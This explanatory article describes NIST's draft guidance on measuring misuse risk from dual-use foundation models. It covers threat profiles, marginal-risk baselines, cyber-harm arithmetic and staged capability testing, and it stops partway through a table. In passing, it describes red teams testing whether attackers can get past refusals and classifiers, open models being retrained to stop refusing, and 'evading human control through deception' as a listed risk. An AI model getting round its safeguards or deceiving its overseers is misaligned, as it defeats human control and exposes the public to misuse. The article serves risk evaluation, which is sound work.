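# How NIST's guidance on dual-use foundation models recommends measuring misuse risk

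## What is the guidance, and what does it count as misuse risk?

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025; "the guidance") is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that build large, general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. It deals only with the risk that someone deliberately uses such a model to do serious harm, for example by getting its help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The guidance covers a model's whole life, from planning to after release, and much of it is about how a developer can measure this risk before releasing the model.

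The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement laboratory and part of the Department of Commerce. It calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials, runs time services and publishes cybersecurity guidance. It does not regulate AI companies.

### Origin and standing

The US AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST, wrote the guidance. Two presidential documents called for guidance of this kind. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines to help developers run red-teaming tests, in which testers play the attacker. A national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 told the institute to advise developers on how to test, evaluate and manage the risks of dual-use foundation models. The institute had already published a first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024),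 that July, and it published the second on 15 January 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order five days later, but the second draft is also based on a statute, the National AI Initiative Act.

The institute has changed its name twice since then. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which it wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The centre now does some of the measuring itself. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job includes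 leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

As of early December 2026, the guidance, AI 800-1, is still a second public draft. NIST's list of AI news includes newer documents on AI measurement but no final version of AI 800-1. Two of the newer NIST drafts, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), cover parts of the same subject. The uplift draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

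The guidance sets objectives, which are outcomes to aim for, and practices for achieving them. Recommendations explain how to carry out each practice well, and documentation would show that a developer had done so. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer may substitute a different practice, in which case NIST suggests keeping a similar level of documentation and explaining why the substitute works at least as well. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that the state of the science may prevent developers from fully achieving some objectives, in which case the practices only bring them closer. A company can therefore follow the guidance faithfully and still not know how risky its model is.

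The guidance is mainly for the "initial developer", the organisation that first builds the model. NIST chose this focus because the initial developer knows most about the model's design, can act early, and controls how anybody else first gets access. The guidance also includes short paragraphs on what other groups can contribute, one each for cloud providers, hosting platforms, firms that adapt the model, app stores, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and ordinary users. The parts on identifying, measuring, mitigating and monitoring risk are the most relevant to outside evaluators.

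### The terms

NIST defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm. As in NIST's earlier AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to AI risks, "risk" combines how likely the harm is with how large it would be. The guidance's main text gives no formula for combining them. Developers may estimate likelihood and impact in numbers, words, or both.

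A test of the model alone therefore cannot measure its misuse risk. Two equally capable models can carry different risks. For example, two models might be equally good at finding flaws in software, but one is available only through an online service that its developer monitors, while anybody can download the other and retrain it to stop refusing requests. NIST says misuse risk also depends on the motives and resources of malicious actors, the products into which firms build the model, and society's defences. Large-scale harm also tends to require a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. Controls on dangerous physical materials may affect the real risk more than the model's capabilities do.

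The guidance covers *dual-use foundation models* and takes its definition of them word for word from the revoked executive order. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and can be applied in many contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception.

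Because of the clause about easy modification, a developer has to test more than how the model performs when training ends. The definition also applies to models with safeguards against dangerous use, so a company cannot take its model out of scope by training it to refuse dangerous requests.

Whether a model falls under the guidance depends on how well it does at dangerous tasks, but developers learn that by taking the measurements the guidance recommends. They therefore start with a forecast, made before training, that relies on *proxy models*, which are models already in use whose capabilities may be similar to those of the planned one. If people have been using a comparable model to write malicious code, that is evidence about the planned model too. NIST advises developers to prioritize proxy models that are widely deployed and well studied, and to treat the forecast as less certain the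 more the new model differs from them.

A *threat profile* describes one way a model could be misused to cause harm. It has four parts: the malicious task, the actor or actors who might attempt it, how they could use the model for it, and how harm would result. One capability can call for several profiles. NIST's example is automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use quite differently. The two would differ in skill, money and patience, so a developer may learn little about misuse by a nation state from a test that is realistic for a criminal organisation.

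The guidance uses the word *safeguard* throughout but doesn't define it in the glossary. In the practice on implementing safeguards, it in effect means a measure designed to prevent misuse of the model. An appendix gives examples, such as training a model to decline harmful requests, running classifiers (automatic filters) that detect attempted misuse, and restricting the accounts of people who try it. The appendix also includes broader steps, such as releasing a model in stages, working with DNA synthesis firms on screening orders, or delaying development. The first draft listed nearly everything in that appendix under the heading of safeguards, and the second changed the heading to methods to "mitigate misuse risk". The narrower sense of *safeguard* is the useful one for measurement, because a red team can try to get past a refusal or a filter.

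### What falls outside

The guidance does not cover accidents. If a model gives a hospital bad advice and patients suffer, that harms public safety but is not misuse. The guidance also excludes small specialised models, although NIST acknowledges that people can misuse many of them. This leaves a gap in biology, where some of the tools that could help design a dangerous agent are specialised models. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse mentions such tools as an important potential source of risk but leaves their evaluation to other methods.

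The guidance does not strictly separate misuse from accidents. In the same appendix, NIST suggests that organisations may also want to assess unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise, which would ordinarily be called an accident.

The guidance covers the generation of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images of real people without their consent, which it treats as harms that are already happening. It also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these risks has its own appendix, so developers who want to measure them have to rely mostly on the guidance's general practices.

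### Where measurement sits

The guidance has seven objectives: identify potential misuse risk, plan to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access where necessary, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk. Measurement, the fourth objective, depends on the risks identified under the first and informs the mitigation under the fifth.

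Suppose a company plans a model much better at programming than its last one. Under objective 1, before training starts, its staff look at what people have done with comparable models already on the market. They write threat profiles and estimate how likely and how severe the harm in each would be. They then use these estimates to decide what is worth measuring later.

Objective 4 applies once there is a model to test, and it has two practices. In the first, evaluators measure how well the model performs tasks relevant to the threat profiles. NIST recommends doing this during training, after training, and again after engineers build the model into a product. In the second, a red team attacks the safeguards to see whether a malicious actor could get past them. The results can differ, since a model may be able to do something dangerous but reliably refuse, or may refuse nothing but be incapable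 of real help.

Under objective 5, the company uses both results to choose safeguards in proportion to the risk, estimate the "residual risk" that remains with those safeguards in place, and decide how to deploy the model. It may release the model as planned, give access to fewer people, or delay the release. If staff add new safeguards, NIST suggests considering another round of red-teaming before release, since the earlier round tested the system without them.

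When the early forecast is uncertain, the developer should consider measuring more often during development. After release, reports of actual misuse feed back into the risk assessments for the next model. The suggested documentation for objective 1 includes a comparison of past predictions with what proxy models did in the real world, where that information is available. Keeping this record for several years would show a developer whether its forecasts were accurate.

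### What the second draft changed

NIST announced the second draft in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which credits feedback from more than 70 experts and lists the main changes. The draft adds an appendix on existing ways to measure misuse risk and two long appendices that apply the guidance, one to chemical and biological misuse and the other to cyber misuse. It puts more weight on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. It also has a fuller treatment of open models, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download, and more advice for organisations other than developers.

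A comparison of the two texts turns up other differences that affect measurement.

| | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appendices | Glossary; example safeguards | Glossary; example mitigations; measurement tasks; chemical and biological misuse; cyber misuse |
| What objective 4 is meant to measure | Predicted risks, as evidence of actual misuse risk | Capabilities related to misuse, to "help quantify risk" |
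| How much risk is too much | A threshold for each threat profile | No thresholds; mitigations matched to expected capabilities, in light of the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Parts of a threat profile | Capabilities, actor, malicious task | Also the chain of tasks and the way harm would follow |
| Model used for comparison | An existing model with known misuse risks | Deployed models with similar capabilities |
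| Options if risk is not adequately managed | Modify, delay or cancel the deployment | Modify or delay the deployment |

The loss of the thresholds probably matters most. Under NIST's first draft, a developer would have decided in advance how much risk from each threat profile was unacceptable, then compared later measurements with that limit. Under the second draft, the developer still plans concrete steps in case measurements show its mitigations to be inadequate. But it has no preset limit, and the people who judge adequacy may be the same people who want to release the model.

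The change still has some merit. A developer that can measure only capabilities has little use for a risk threshold, and the new wording of objective 4 describes more accurately what the tests measure. The institute's announcement does not mention the removal, so any explanation of it is a guess.

NIST's first draft already recommended comparing the model's help with the other resources available to an actor. The second draft gives marginal risk more weight, partly by putting it in the statement of scope, which limits the guidance to the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces. A model that answers dangerous questions fluently may add very little of this risk if the people who would ask them can already get the same answers elsewhere. To find out, a developer has to measure what those people can do both with and without the model.

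## What should a model's risk be compared with?

"Without the model" can mean that people have only a search engine and ordinary software, that they have last year's AI models, or that they can call on a trained expert. NIST uses all of these comparisons in different parts of the guidance, and the same model can look dangerous under one and harmless under another. The choice of comparison matters from the guidance's first objective, which applies before anyone has trained the model.

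### From forecast to risk estimate

Objective 1 has three practices, which a developer carries out in order. In practice 1.1, the developer forecasts the planned model's capabilities using evidence from proxy models. Besides test scores, this evidence should include how often people misuse the proxy models, how useful those models are for real work that could be turned to harm, and how well their safeguards have held up. Models quite unlike the planned one can also help. If a much weaker model already presents some misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the stronger one.

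Under practice 1.2, the developer turns the forecast into threat profiles. For each profile, staff break the route to harm into steps and note which ones the model could help with. A profile for a gang of fraudsters might list choosing victims, writing to them, keeping up the conversation and moving the money. A language model could help a lot with the writing but hardly at all with moving the money. NIST recommends drawing on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and planning how to add profiles as new kinds of misuse are discovered.

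In practice 1.3, the developer estimates, for each profile, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST tells developers to account for tools that threat actors already have, "such as existing models or other digital tools", and to assess marginal risk against that baseline. For the fraudsters, the baseline might include another company's chatbot that already writes just as well. The developer also considers whether the model would make the activity cheaper, larger or more frequent, how many people might attempt it, and what barriers they would face.

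NIST's first draft had developers write the threat profiles first, then assess their impact, and only then forecast the model's capabilities. Starting with the forecast instead saves work on threats that the model could not affect, but a capability missing from the forecast may then have no threat profile.

### The case for measuring only what a model adds

NIST supports its use of marginal risk by citing Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that getting dangerous output from a model is not enough to show that releasing it is dangerous. For example, open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. Two researchers could read the same output and disagree about the risk because only one of them has considered where else people could find it.

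Kapoor and colleagues propose an assessment in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk beyond these.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven studies of misuse, covering subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the assessments incomplete. They concluded that none of the six studies was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but not that the studies were wrong.

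They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had other automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Image-editing software had existed for decades, but open image models let people without any skill make such pictures of a particular person, and there were already documented victims.

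Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than absolute risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. A developer can compare how two groups perform on a task without knowing how many people would attempt the actual misuse.

One weakness of focusing on marginal risk is that, if nobody has done a proper comparison, a developer eager to release a model may treat the lack of evidence as a finding that the risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework gives no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of a release, and that it covers only known kinds of risk.

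### Three baselines

The guidance contains three main baselines. One is what people can do without AI. NIST refers to it in the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, which gives internet use and bioinformatics tools as examples of current resources. Another is the AI models already available, which practice 1.3 includes among existing tools. The third is the performance of human experts, which both domain appendices recommend measuring.

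Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Suppose that 100 untrained people attempt a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one:

| What the people have | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Internet and ordinary software | 10 |
| Best AI model already available | 30 |
| New model | 35 |
| Expert training, no AI | 60 |

Compared with a world without AI, the new model adds 25 successes and more than triples the success rate. Compared with the best available model, it adds only five. The result is still 25 successes short of what experts achieve. A company could truthfully report any one of these comparisons alone, and each would give readers a very different impression.

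Comparing a model with those already available shows a developer roughly what would change if it released the model now. Comparing it with a world without AI shows how far AI as a whole has changed the risk. Comparing it with experts measures its ability, but does not by itself give the marginal risk. A model that is worse than an expert can still greatly help someone who has no expert to ask, while a government laboratory with many experts may gain little from a model that is as good as they are. NIST therefore recommends the expert baseline for judging whether a model is nearing expert performance or bringing non-experts closer to it, and suggests also measuring how novices perform on their own.

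A developer that uses existing models as its baseline also has to decide which of them count. In 2026, CAISI, NIST's AI centre, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. It concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. GLM-5.2 therefore added nothing new compared with the closed models, but it was probably the best model yet for a criminal who wanted one that no company could monitor or switch off. The relevant baseline is what the actor in the threat profile can actually use, so a closed model that reliably refuses the request should not count for much.

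### Using a proxy model instead of a costly test

Comparison with an existing model can also replace tests that a developer cannot afford. In NIST's biology example, researchers have already tested model A in a laboratory study, so they know something about how much it helps people with real bench work. The developer of model B has no laboratory, but can give both models the same written questions about laboratory troubleshooting. NIST says the developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable if B scores significantly lower than A.

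This reasoning works only if the written test ranks models in the same order as their usefulness in a laboratory. It also depends on what the researchers found out about model A. In NIST's example, A gave "sufficient uplift for viral synthesis", meaning enough help to make a virus. This makes the example weak, because a less helpful model might still give enough help. The reasoning would be much safer if A had given hardly any help, because a weaker model would then probably give hardly any either.

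The method is also less useful to the developer of the most capable model, because the comparison suggests an upper limit on risk only when the new model scores below a well-understood one. NIST partly addresses this by recommending that developers compare their test results with what proxy models have done in the real world. That record could show, for example, whether earlier rises in test scores came with more actual misuse.

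### Appendix E's arithmetic

NIST also outlines how to quantify the marginal risk of cyber misuse. Appendix E starts from the harm that a category of attack already does, because the common formula of multiplying an event's impact by its likelihood is awkward for everyday cybercrime, which consists of many separate attacks. Developers can estimate this existing harm from reported losses plus indirect costs, such as lost business and spending on defence. For harms with no obvious price, such as damage to national security, NIST suggests using related spending, a non-monetary measure or the combined estimates of independent experts.

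The developer then estimates how the model would change attackers' output. NIST describes three ways in which it might:

- **Automation** lets each attacker attempt more attacks with the same resources.
- **Attainment** makes an attempt more likely to succeed, for instance because the attacker can now use more sophisticated techniques.
- **Accessibility** lets more people attempt the attack at all.

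NIST works through an example of automation. A model takes over a task that uses up 20% of the time an operation needs. If an attack used to take ten hours, it now takes eight, so in a 40-hour week an attacker can make five attempts where there used to be four. In general:

attempts multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time automated) = 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

If harm rises in proportion to attempts, total harm becomes 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline. For a type of crime that costs $1 billion a year (an invented figure), the marginal risk would be $250 million a year. NIST notes that the example assumes perfect efficiency, meaning that the attacker loses no time supervising the model or correcting its mistakes and spends all the time saved on further attacks.

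NIST's example stops there, but the other two effects fit the same approach. Total harm is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes, times the success rate, times the harm per success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model also raises the success rate from 4% to 5%, which is a factor of 1.25, and increases the number of attackers by 10%, a factor of 1.1. Then:

1.25 × 1.25 × 1.1 = 1.72

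The marginal risk is now 0.72 of the baseline. Adding the three increases would give 0.60. Multiplying them gives a larger result because the extra attackers also make more attempts, and the extra attempts are more likely to succeed.

The result is sensitive to errors in the inputs. Each row below changes one of the invented numbers and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Automation | Success rate | Attackers | Total | Marginal risk |
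|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.72 | 0.72 |
| Success rate stays at 4% | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| Success rate rises to 6% | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Task takes 10% of the time | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| Task takes 40% of the time | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 2.29 | 1.29 |
| 50% more attackers | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.34 | 1.34 |

If the estimate of the new success rate is off by one percentage point in either direction, the marginal risk could be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.06 times the baseline. Few developers are likely to know real attackers' success rates that precisely.

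The automation formula also becomes less believable as models do more of the work. Under the formula, automating half of an operation doubles the number of attempts, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating everything would make it infinite. Something else must limit the number of attempts well before that, such as the cost of running the model or the number of targets worth attacking.

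NIST warns that real effects are unlikely to be linear even in simple cases. Doubling the number of attacks might cause less than twice the harm, because attackers have already hit the easiest targets. It might also cause more than twice the harm, if cheaper attacks attract people who would not otherwise have attacked. NIST advises developers to work out whether such effects increase or reduce the harm and correct for them, or to use a model that includes the connections between the variables.

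Researchers have since built models of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which the estimated probability of one factor can depend on another. It first estimates a baseline for each scenario, which is the risk if attackers make no significant use of AI. It then estimates how much risk AI would add if every attacker used it fully, so the result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the baseline from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, with a review by at least one expert in the field.

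This baseline differs from NIST's. Appendix E starts from current harm, which includes whatever attackers already do with AI. Current harm is easier to observe, since losses appear in the news and in insurers' accounts. A world without AI gets harder to observe as more attackers use AI, and researchers will eventually have to rely on old data or informed guesses.

For rare but very damaging events, NIST returns to the more traditional formula:

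marginal risk = impact × increase in likelihood

Suppose an attack would cost $10 billion and a model raises its yearly probability from 1% to 1.5%. The marginal risk is $10 billion × 0.005, or $50 million a year. Real numbers would be hard to find. NIST suggests combining independent expert estimates or studying major past attacks. Because marginal risk depends on the difference between two small probabilities, modest disagreements can change the estimate a lot. If one expert thought the new probability was 2%, the estimate would double, and if another thought it was still 1%, the estimate would be zero.

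*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing marginal risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean many more extra deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Readers can therefore learn little from a result such as "0.25 of the baseline" unless the developer also gives the size of the baseline.

### When the baseline moves

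In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in vulnerability detection to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models, and they stated their assumption that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Researchers did this as a test, but it shows why a 2024 estimate of marginal risk cannot simply be applied to a 2026 model.

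Epoch AI also estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had that much earlier. That summer, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap varied with the test, with GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short, specific tasks and nearly seven behind on a long simulated attack.

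A baseline set before training may therefore be out of date by the time the developer releases the model. A capability that only a monitored, closed model offers in January could be available for anyone to download by August. If the developer then releases an equally capable open model, it can fairly report that the model adds little to what is already available. NIST recommends updating risk assessments as conditions change. This keeps the comparison accurate, but it also means the baseline rises as more capable models become available.

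A serious objection is that if every developer compares its model with the last one released, total risk can rise substantially without any single release appearing to add much. Suppose developers accept any model that adds less than 25% to the existing risk, and each new model adds 20%. Every release would pass, but after six releases the risk would have nearly tripled (1.2⁶ ≈ 3.0). At one release every six months, that would take three years.

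Several papers make this objection. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the one before. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports that developers use different baselines, and warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk grow undetected.

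Competition could make the problem worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a company counting its competitors' expected models in the baseline may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. GovAI adds that standards might also collapse suddenly if one company drops its safeguards and many others follow at once.

Each developer's marginal risk can look small even when the total risk is plainly too high. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects to marginal risk as an institutional concept because it can justify unacceptable risk-taking, and a simple calculation supports this concern. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance would be 99.2%. With only two of them, it would still be 96%, so each developer could say that it adds only about three percentage points.

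The best reply is that comparing a model with those already available still helps a developer decide whether to release it. If people can already download an equally useful model, withholding a second one prevents little harm, and attributing the whole risk to the second model would be a mistake. Total risk does rise, but one company may be unable to reverse the rise by withholding its model. On this view, developers should keep measuring marginal risk, and somebody should track the total separately. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* similarly recommends that developers say which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

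The reply is persuasive for a company whose new model is much like those already available, but models with equal scores may not be equally risky. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5. On the tasks that both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A comparison of capabilities alone would miss this difference, and would also miss that V4-Pro's developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. NIST does tell developers to consider cost, so an assessment that followed practice 1.3 closely should include the difference in cost.

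The reply is also weaker for the leading company. Later releases will be compared with its new model, so the model's effect on risk may extend to models that competitors then feel free to release. A comparison with today's models omits this effect.

A fixed reference point would make the gradual rise in total risk visible. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes static historical standards and marginal risk as two approaches that developers choose between. Developers could use both, reporting how much risk a model adds beyond the tools available now and how much total risk has changed since, say, 2023. NIST suggests that developers record which proxy models they used for their forecasts, but it does not recommend keeping any baseline fixed. The risk thresholds in the first draft of its guidance might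 have served as a limit on total risk, depending on how developers set them, but the second draft has no such thresholds.

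## How should a model's dangerous capabilities be tested?

All of these comparisons depend on knowing what the new model can do. Practice 4.1 of the guidance describes how to find out. To support its recommendations, NIST sorts possible tests in appendix C by how they work and what their results can show.

### Cheap tests first

NIST recommends testing a model several times, from training through to the finished product. Tests during training give a developer time to arrange better security or safeguards, but a reassuring result soon goes out of date because the finished model may be more capable. The product should also be tested because it may add web search or the ability to run code. A model that can only describe how to analyse a data file may do the analysis itself once it can run code. NIST's first draft suggested repeated testing during development mainly where the forecast of the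 model's capabilities was uncertain.

Frequent testing would be very expensive if each round meant a laboratory study. NIST therefore suggests starting with automated or otherwise cheap tests, and moving on to more expensive and precise ones only if the results are inconclusive or suggest a dangerous capability. A developer might start with a few hundred written biology questions, which a computer can mark in minutes. It might then pay experts to question the model, and run a study of people doing practical work only if the experts were worried.

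NIST expects some false alarms, because a model that looks dangerous on a cheap benchmark may do much worse under realistic conditions. False alarms cost the developer money, but missing a dangerous model is worse because the developer then does no further tests. The cheap test should therefore be one that a dangerous model would almost certainly score well on.

### Why failing an easy task is good evidence

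A model that fails a task much easier than the dangerous one probably cannot do the dangerous one either, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. Similarly, someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, but many people who can swim a length would never get across.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose that, before any testing, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model can do a dangerous task. It then gives the model one of three tests:

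| Test | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a harmless model passes | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, well run | 98% | 60% | 29% | 1% |
| Easier task, badly run | 70% | 40% | 30% | 11% |
| Harder task, well run | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. For a fail on the well-run easier task:

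(0.2 × 0.02) ÷ (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.40) = 0.012

Failing the easier task cuts the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 1%, while passing it raises the probability only to 29%. Passing a task harder than the dangerous one is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing it does little to show that the model is safe, because most dangerous models would fail too.

In its first draft, NIST described cheap tests as simpler tasks that would be easier for the model than the real capability of concern. It also asked developers to document the possibility that their test tasks were harder than the real one. In practice 4.1 of the second draft, NIST asks only for cheap tests on tasks "related to real-world harm". The point about easier tasks now appears in appendix C and in practice 4.2, on red-teaming safeguards, where NIST asks that any substitute task be at least as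 easy to achieve as the real harm. A developer who reads only practice 4.1 could give a model a cheap test that is harder than the real task and wrongly conclude from its failure that the model is safe.

It can also be difficult to know which task is easier for the model, because models have uneven skills. A model may write a complicated program correctly and then miscount the items in a list. NIST says only that experts "may have some confidence" that one task is significantly easier than another, which seems about right.

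Cheap tests also become less useful as models improve. When the leading models all do very well on a benchmark, evaluators call it *saturated*, because it no longer distinguishes between them. A low score on a saturated test can still show that a weak model doesn't need further testing, but the strongest models will score high and need the more expensive tests too. Staged testing therefore saves the least money for developers of the strongest models, which most need testing.

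### Getting the model's best performance

The badly run test in the table is much less informative because a dangerous model could easily fail it. The evaluators might have written a confusing prompt or left out a tool that the model needed. Work to avoid such failures is called *elicitation*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines it in *Best Practice* (2026) as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities in order to measure them at the level that matters for the evaluation.

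NIST's second draft tells developers to "maximize" a model's performance by adjusting prompts, fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), building software scaffolding around it, or using other means. Scaffolding lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a task in several steps. The first draft called only for systems "reasonably optimized" for the test, which was meant to find out what a threat actor could achieve with the model's weights and other tools.

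The newer wording is stricter but gives evaluators no clear stopping point, since another week of work might always raise the score a little. "Reasonably optimized" is more practical, but a company that wants to release its model could decide early that it has done enough. Under both drafts, evaluators should account for any gap between their own effort and what a threat actor could put in. A developer that spends two days on prompts, for example, learns little about what a criminal group could do with an open-weight model in six months. A workable target is to match the most capable actor in the threat profile and report any shortfall.

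Elicitation also involves many small settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers and which company runs it. The International Network says longer reasoning generally improves performance at a higher cost. The choice of company matters because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. To make sure the model is working properly, the International Network suggests comparing results on a small sample with the developer's published scores. Evaluators should also record whether safeguards were switched on, because a model that refuses every question scores zero whether or not it knows the answers.

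The number of attempts can matter even more. Some evaluators count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, a measure known as pass@k. If a model has a 10% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

So the same model could score 10% or 65%. Which figure is more realistic depends on the threat profile. An attacker who can see at once whether a program worked can keep trying, so the higher figure is more realistic. A novice following laboratory advice may not be able to tell good answers from bad ones, and may run out of materials after a few mistakes, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

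### Keeping the test separate from training

A benchmark can also overstate a model's capabilities if its questions were in the training data, because the model may have memorized the answers. This is called *contamination*. NIST recommends avoiding overlap between training and test data and measuring any that remains.

If a model scores too high on a safety test, its developer will err on the side of caution with that model but may underestimate the risk of another model compared with it. Suppose model A, which researchers already understand well, saw 30 of a test's 100 questions in training. It answers all 30 correctly and half of the others, for a total of 65. The new model B saw none of the questions and scores 60. A developer using A as a proxy model would conclude that B is weaker and therefore safer, although B gets 60% of unseen questions right and A gets only 50%.

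Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the danger. NIST does this in its AI Technology Evaluation, a programme launched in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme starts with large models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

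Elicitation can cause a similar problem without any leak. If evaluators try 20 prompts on the same 50 questions and report the best score, their result partly reflects luck. If every prompt would get 50% right in the long run and the scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would typically score about 63%.

The International Network calls tuning a test on the same questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets:

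- A handful, perhaps two to five, for trying things out by hand.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the total, for choosing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final score only.

These percentages are rules of thumb, because the number of questions in each set matters more. A 40-question benchmark would leave eight to twelve questions for the final score, too few for a precise result.

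### Experts and records

NIST wants relevant experts to help create the tests so that they resemble real situations. The first draft's version of practice 4.1 did not include this advice. Without such experts, programmers could write hard biology questions that have little to do with what stops people in a laboratory. An expert can say which steps usually go wrong and whether a vague answer from the model would help someone attempting them.

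NIST suggests three kinds of documentation:

- The tasks used for each threat profile, with their results and a representative sample of the data.
- A description of the method that would let somebody else repeat the test, including the prompts, settings and any models used for grading.
- An analysis of how the tasks relate to the capabilities and the misuse risks, with their uncertainties and limitations.

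The analysis matters most for judging risk, because a test can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. The International Network gives more detailed advice on making a test repeatable. It recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and recording the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code.

Publishing test questions makes them more likely to end up in the next model's training data, and some could also help an attacker. NIST allows for these risks by letting developers keep sensitive documentation internal or share it only with appropriate authorities.

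### How appendix C describes a test

Appendix C describes tests along five dimensions. The environment, which has six types, is everything the model can interact with during the test:

| Environment | What the model works with | One of NIST's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | A fixed prompt | Widely used public benchmarks |
| Question and answer with tools | A prompt plus relevant software | Biology questions with bioinformatics tools |
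| Computer environment | A working computer, sometimes on a network | Training a machine-learning model, then scoring it on hidden data |
| Human interaction | A conversation with a person | A biosecurity expert plays a malicious user and grades the replies |
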